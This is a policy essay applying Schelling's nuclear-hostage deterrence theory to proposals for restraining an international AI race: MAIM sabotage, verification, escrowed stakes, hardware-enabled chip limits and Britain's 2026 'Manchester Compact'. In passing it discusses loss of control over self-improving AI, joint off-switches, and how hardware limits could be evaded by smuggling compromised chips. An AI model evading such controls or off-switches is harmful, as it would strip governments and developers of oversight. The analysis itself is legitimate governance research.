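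A rival that badly wants to win is less of a problem for Schelling's argument, because he assumed only that neither government could win without losing what it valued. Butler's criticism is more serious. A large force built for retaliation can look like one built for attack, and the other side then builds more. Schelling would answer that governments should buy submarines but not weapons that can disarm an enemy. Both governments bought the submarines, but they also bought accurate missiles. Their record is stronger evidence against the policy they followed than against his condition for stability, but it also suggests that governments find that condition hard to accept.

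### Threatening people who have done nothing

Scarry complains that Schelling never asks whether nuclear deterrence is right. Schelling compares nuclear threats to extortion but does not suggest that anyone give them up.

In the best-known illustration of the moral objection, the theologian Paul Ramsey imagined in the 1960s that nobody died on the roads one holiday weekend because every driver had found a baby tied to his front bumper. The scheme would save lives, but it would still be a terrible thing to do to the babies. The philosopher Steven Lee argued in the 1980s that nuclear deterrence is hostage-holding in the ordinary sense, because a government threatens innocent people, without their consent, in order to control what someone else does. On this view, the threat wrongs them even if the government never launches a missile.

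Michael Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that people in a targeted city, unlike the babies tied to car bumpers in Ramsey's analogy, go about their normal lives. He still thought the threat immoral and accepted it only because he saw no other way to prevent something worse. Ramsey thought a government might aim only at military targets and rely on the civilian deaths that would follow anyway to deter an attack. American officials said in 1973 that they did not target population "per se", but factories and people are in the same places. Amadae also cites documents from the Carter administration showing that civilians remained targets.

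Schelling's comparison makes the question of consent harder to avoid. Medieval kings gave their own children as hostages, while a nuclear government gives everyone's. Someone who judges only by results may accept this if deterrence prevented a war. Butler once believed that it had, but later decided that the Cold War was too complicated for anyone to know yet.

### Defending people instead

In 1973 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who soon afterwards headed the government's arms control agency, objected that the country's safety rested on a readiness to kill hostages en masse. He also doubted that deterrence could last indefinitely without an accident or a leader it failed to restrain. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to research weapons, some of them in space, that would shoot down missiles in flight.

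If both countries had perfect shields, neither would need hostages. Reaching that point is difficult because a partial shield mainly helps the side that strikes first, and a rival can answer it with more missiles or decoys. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, proposed in 1985 that a defence should have to survive attack and cost less to expand than the missiles needed to overwhelm it. The United States never deployed Reagan's shield, but it left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build a limited defence against countries such as North Korea.

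President Trump revived the larger ambition in January 2025 by ordering a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by major powers. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme, Golden Dome, now has a narrower first stage, which by 2028 should protect against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would rely on new technology. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. The general in charge puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out Trump's original order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

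Funding for Golden Dome is uncertain. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in November that a Republican-led Senate committee wanted to cut the latest request sharply. The programme's deputy director said in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) that work continues with funds already committed from fiscal 2026.

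The first stage would leave Americans exposed to a full Russian attack. It might make the balance more stable by protecting the people who would order retaliation. The later stage could unsettle China much sooner than Russia. China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A few hundred good interceptors would matter far more against what remained of China's force after a first strike than against what remained of Russia's.

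Limits on offensive weapons have lapsed too. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic arms, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In August, when the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) recounted how Moscow had offered to keep the limits and Washington had declined, preferring to seek a better agreement that included China. Both populations are as exposed as before, but no treaty now limits the strategic forces that threaten them.

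On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply.

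## Mutual vulnerability in proposals to restrain an AI race

Some strategists want to restrain the race to build advanced AI by keeping each country's projects vulnerable to sabotage by its rivals. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, a government that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but losing an AI project is a much smaller penalty than nuclear destruction.

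### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from a country that alone has superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. That country could design new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to disarm a nuclear power. It could also lose control of the system, which would endanger its rivals as much as itself. Rivals would therefore fear the project whether or not it went to plan. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

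Rivals can also find a government's project to dominate AI and interfere with it. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to lax security at most AI laboratories and a fragile supply chain for the best chips. Rivals' methods could range from covert interference to open military attack. A government that expects such a response should conclude that a bid for dominance would fail, and so not make one.

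Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this mutual vulnerability may soon arise by itself, and suggest ways to keep it stable. Governments would tell one another which steps would provoke which responses, up to threats against assets unrelated to AI. They would build datacentres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also agree not to harden datacentres against sabotage, much as the ABM Treaty restricted missile defences. AI-assisted inspections could check what a datacentre was doing, and joint off-switches could stop a dangerous project without an attack.

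Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps and gives each a rough probability. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three steps hold is therefore about 25%. These figures are guesses, but they show that MAIM can fail even if each step is more likely than not.

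### Stopping a project without punishing it

Under MAIM, each side leaves the forbidden project itself exposed to attack, rather than a separate hostage. A side that stands to lose only the project will keep pursuing such projects unless it expects to be caught nearly every time.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised this objection in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a country loses about as much by halting its own AI programme as it does if rivals sabotage the programme. It may therefore decide that it might as well try to continue the programme.

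Suppose a project costs a country 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, but rivals have a 0.8 chance of stopping it. The table compares the country's payoffs when it loses only the project with its payoffs when it also loses a separate stake worth 20.

| | Project succeeds (0.2) | Rivals stop it (0.8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage alone | 90 | −10 | 10 |
| Sabotage and a stake of 20 | 90 | −30 | −6 |

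The project is still worth trying if the only threat is sabotage, but adding a stake above 12.5 makes it a losing bet. Without a stake, rivals would need a better than 90% chance of stopping the project to deter it, or better than 99% if the prize were worth 1,000.

Sabotage is unlikely to be that reliable. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, and that an attack on scattered hardware will miss much of it. In exercises in which people played the American and Chinese governments, Abecassis saw covert sabotage slow both sides' projects but stop neither. He adds that MAIM might still work because governments are often cautious, and one that faces a high chance of losing a huge investment may give it up even if the expected gain outweighs the expected loss.

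The top rung of MAIM's ladder, threatening a rival's non-AI assets, would supply the missing stake because it puts something beyond the project at risk. MIRI notes that this goes from denying a rival its prize to punishing it, and carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. The threat is also harder to believe, because a government that has already stopped the project gains little by destroying something else. King Stephen had the same difficulty with John Marshal's son. If the government would take the stake only half the time, the average loss in the example falls from 16 to 8, and the project yields 2 again.

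An attack on a datacentre that trains new AI might accidentally destroy something else the offender values, because the datacentre may also serve paying customers. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones and spare the acceptable ones. Precise sabotage protects bystanders, but it also lets the offender keep more of what it values.

### Poor visibility and the temptation to strike first

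MAIM requires governments to know how far their rivals have got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the things easiest to watch, such as chips and datacentres, give an incomplete picture of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms. Watching chips could also cause false alarms. If China stockpiled them for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and recommend sabotage.

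Arnold fears that each side will expect an attack if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so will decide to attack first. This is the position of the two gunfighters. The RAND researchers warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence because it depends on each side being able to launch a successful first strike.

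The critics disagree with MAIM's supporters about whether to harden AI projects against attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile attack will be left, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments could deliberately increase their ability to see and sabotage each other's projects. Mazarr instead wants datacentres to be hidden, dispersed and defended, and the United States and China to pledge formally not to attack each other's AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also favour resilience.

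Schelling wanted cities exposed and weapons safe, but an advanced datacentre could be both valuable to its owner and threatening to its rivals. Whether it is safe to leave the datacentre exposed depends largely on what its owner could still do after losing it. If the owner's ability to strike back lies elsewhere, the owner can risk waiting when a warning is unclear. An owner whose weapons and cyber defences run on the same datacentres has the same reason to act early as the owner of an exposed missile.

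Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard, because it relies on pre-emption, not retaliation. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that a government that stops a project in time doesn't need a secure second strike, and that the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They add that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM only has to last until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify.

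Relying on pre-emption answers the complaint that MAIM lacks the machinery of nuclear deterrence, but it gives up the main advantage of holding a hostage, which is that a government can wait to act until it is sure its rival has broken a promise. Pre-emption has to come before the rival's project succeeds, when the evidence may still be poor.

### The red line in late 2026

The clearest line MAIM's supporters have proposed is fully autonomous AI research, in which a large number of AI systems build their successors without people. They call this an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from research in which AI only assists. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections this process would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. Abecassis thinks it might happen too fast for them to respond. He also expects AI's contribution to research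 to grow smoothly, so a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack.

Evidence from 2026 supports him on the second point. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that OpenAI valued its use of research agents in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, so Anthropic had not crossed the line, but nothing obvious separates 26% from 50% or 50% from 90%. A foreign government would also have to rely on the company's own estimate or on spies.

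British prime minister Andy Burnham said at the end of November that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In response, he called for an international agreement and did not threaten to attack anyone's datacentres.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But a vague line works less well against a change of a few percentage points a month inside a company than against a sudden attack whose damage everyone would notice. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres. Governments could monitor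 that more easily, but they would give up some of AI's benefits by stopping that early.

### From threats to verified agreements

Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a route to verified agreements, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors show that it is harmless. Abecassis finds this circular. If a government cannot see whether its rival has crossed a line, it cannot credibly threaten to respond, so it cannot use that threat to obtain inspections. One possible solution is to treat refusing inspections as the breach, since everyone can see a refusal, but the refusal would still need a penalty.

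In a binding agreement on AI, verification would provide the detection that Schelling asked for, and a stake would provide the penalty. Detection will be hard because AI's civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. For this reason, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set standards to make military AI recognizable. A company that broke the standards could lose access to valuable markets. That access would be a stake, though it would probably restrain companies more than a government that thought its survival was in danger.

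A joint off-switch could serve as both an enforcement tool and a hostage, depending on who controls it. If either government can use it alone, each can stop the other's project as soon as it finds a breach, but can also abuse that power in an unrelated quarrel. If both must agree, neither can abuse the switch, but a government that cheats can refuse to turn off its own project. Either way, switching off a forbidden project deprives its owner of no more than sabotage would, so the switch becomes a hostage only if it also controls AI that the owner is entitled to use.

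### Assets in escrow and the power shift problem

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival if AI gave it overwhelming power. They accept that such power may be impossible and that fear of it could start a war. Most ordinary assurances fail their test, because an aggressive government would also make friendly speeches or pay large sums up front if this kept its rivals quiet until it was too strong to resist. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word makes the promise more credible.

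Patell and Guest consider escrow, in which the United States alone gives a hostage: an independent third party holds American assets and returns them only if the United States keeps its promise. They think it would be hard to decide when to return the assets, because a government could wait until it had everything back and attack the next day. Their best answer is AI chips. The United States could keep a large number of chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

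Unlike a king's plain daughter, the chips would be valuable to the host, so the host might invent a breach to keep them. A rule that the host must destroy forfeited chips would reduce that temptation, if the host followed it.

The greatest difficulty is what Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem. A country has to hand over its stake before AI makes it dominant, but the stake must still restrain it afterwards. Suppose it deposits assets worth a tenth of its yearly output, and AI then makes its economy ten times larger. The deposit is now worth a hundredth of its yearly output, while the gain from cheating may be control of the world. The country might also be able to retake the deposit by force. In the earlier condition on q and H, the gain from cheating rises while the hostage loses value and its forfeiture becomes less certain.

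Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. A government tempted by world domination seems unlikely to be deterred by the loss of such objects. Their idea for preventing theft is more promising. If the third party could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, the United States would have to strike both its victim and the third party at once.

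The timing of the forfeiture may matter more than the size of the stake. In the example with a stake of 20, the country loses its stake when rivals stop its project, before it has become dominant. A stake is therefore likely to work better if it backs a promise not to *build* a dangerous system than if it backs a promise not to *misuse* one, but verification must be good enough to catch the project early.

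The problem would also be smaller if nuclear weapons still protected weaker countries. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable, because nobody could test one realistically and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or keep its systems off networks. If he is right, even a dominant country's cities would remain hostages. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that feared losing its deterrent might attack even if the fear was mistaken.

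### Limits built into chips

Another approach is to make cheating impossible, as Schelling's two countries did when they destroyed whatever made an island useful for war. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added processor that could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it would do in future. If the restriction worked, a government would keep its promise even if it feared no penalty, and the power shift problem would matter less.

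Rivals would first have to trust the chips. They could design the added processor together, or each bloc could supply one of two processors whose outputs had to match. Each bloc might also build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, since it would want a casing its rival couldn't open. Inspectors would watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one in a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. But if someone needed only one compromised chip to smuggle out a powerful model, that test would have just a 0.1% chance of catching it.

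Hardware limits can reduce the number of promises that a hostage has to secure, but they don't remove the need for one, because breaking the limits must itself carry a penalty. Aarne and Petrie assume that governments would deter tampering by retaliating once they detected it. A country could also try to make or stockpile unrestricted chips in secret. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop. They also note that restricted AI could still help with general research, which might lead to new weapons. A limit that prevented this research would also prevent much useful science.

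### What governments had proposed by December 2026

Britain made the most specific recent proposal for an international agreement. In September, Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global deal, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On November 30 he named it the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

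- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The British government's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's expertise in testing AI. Independent checks and incident reports would help detect breaches, but none of the four guardrails includes a penalty or a stake. The same announcement promises tougher fines under a British cybersecurity bill, but a government can only impose such fines on companies in its own courts, not on another government.

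A stake would better suit promises to admit inspectors and report incidents, because a government can choose whether to keep them and losing the stake would mostly punish bad faith. It would be less suited to a promise that an AI won't misbehave. In a letter that Faisal quotes, the institute told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend, so honest governments would lose their stakes too.

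Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, a role close to that of Schelling's trusted third person, but so far he has not asked anyone to give Britain anything to hold as security. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants an international agreement before he introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China to take part. Under the terms published so far, either country could sign the compact and break it, losing only its reputation.
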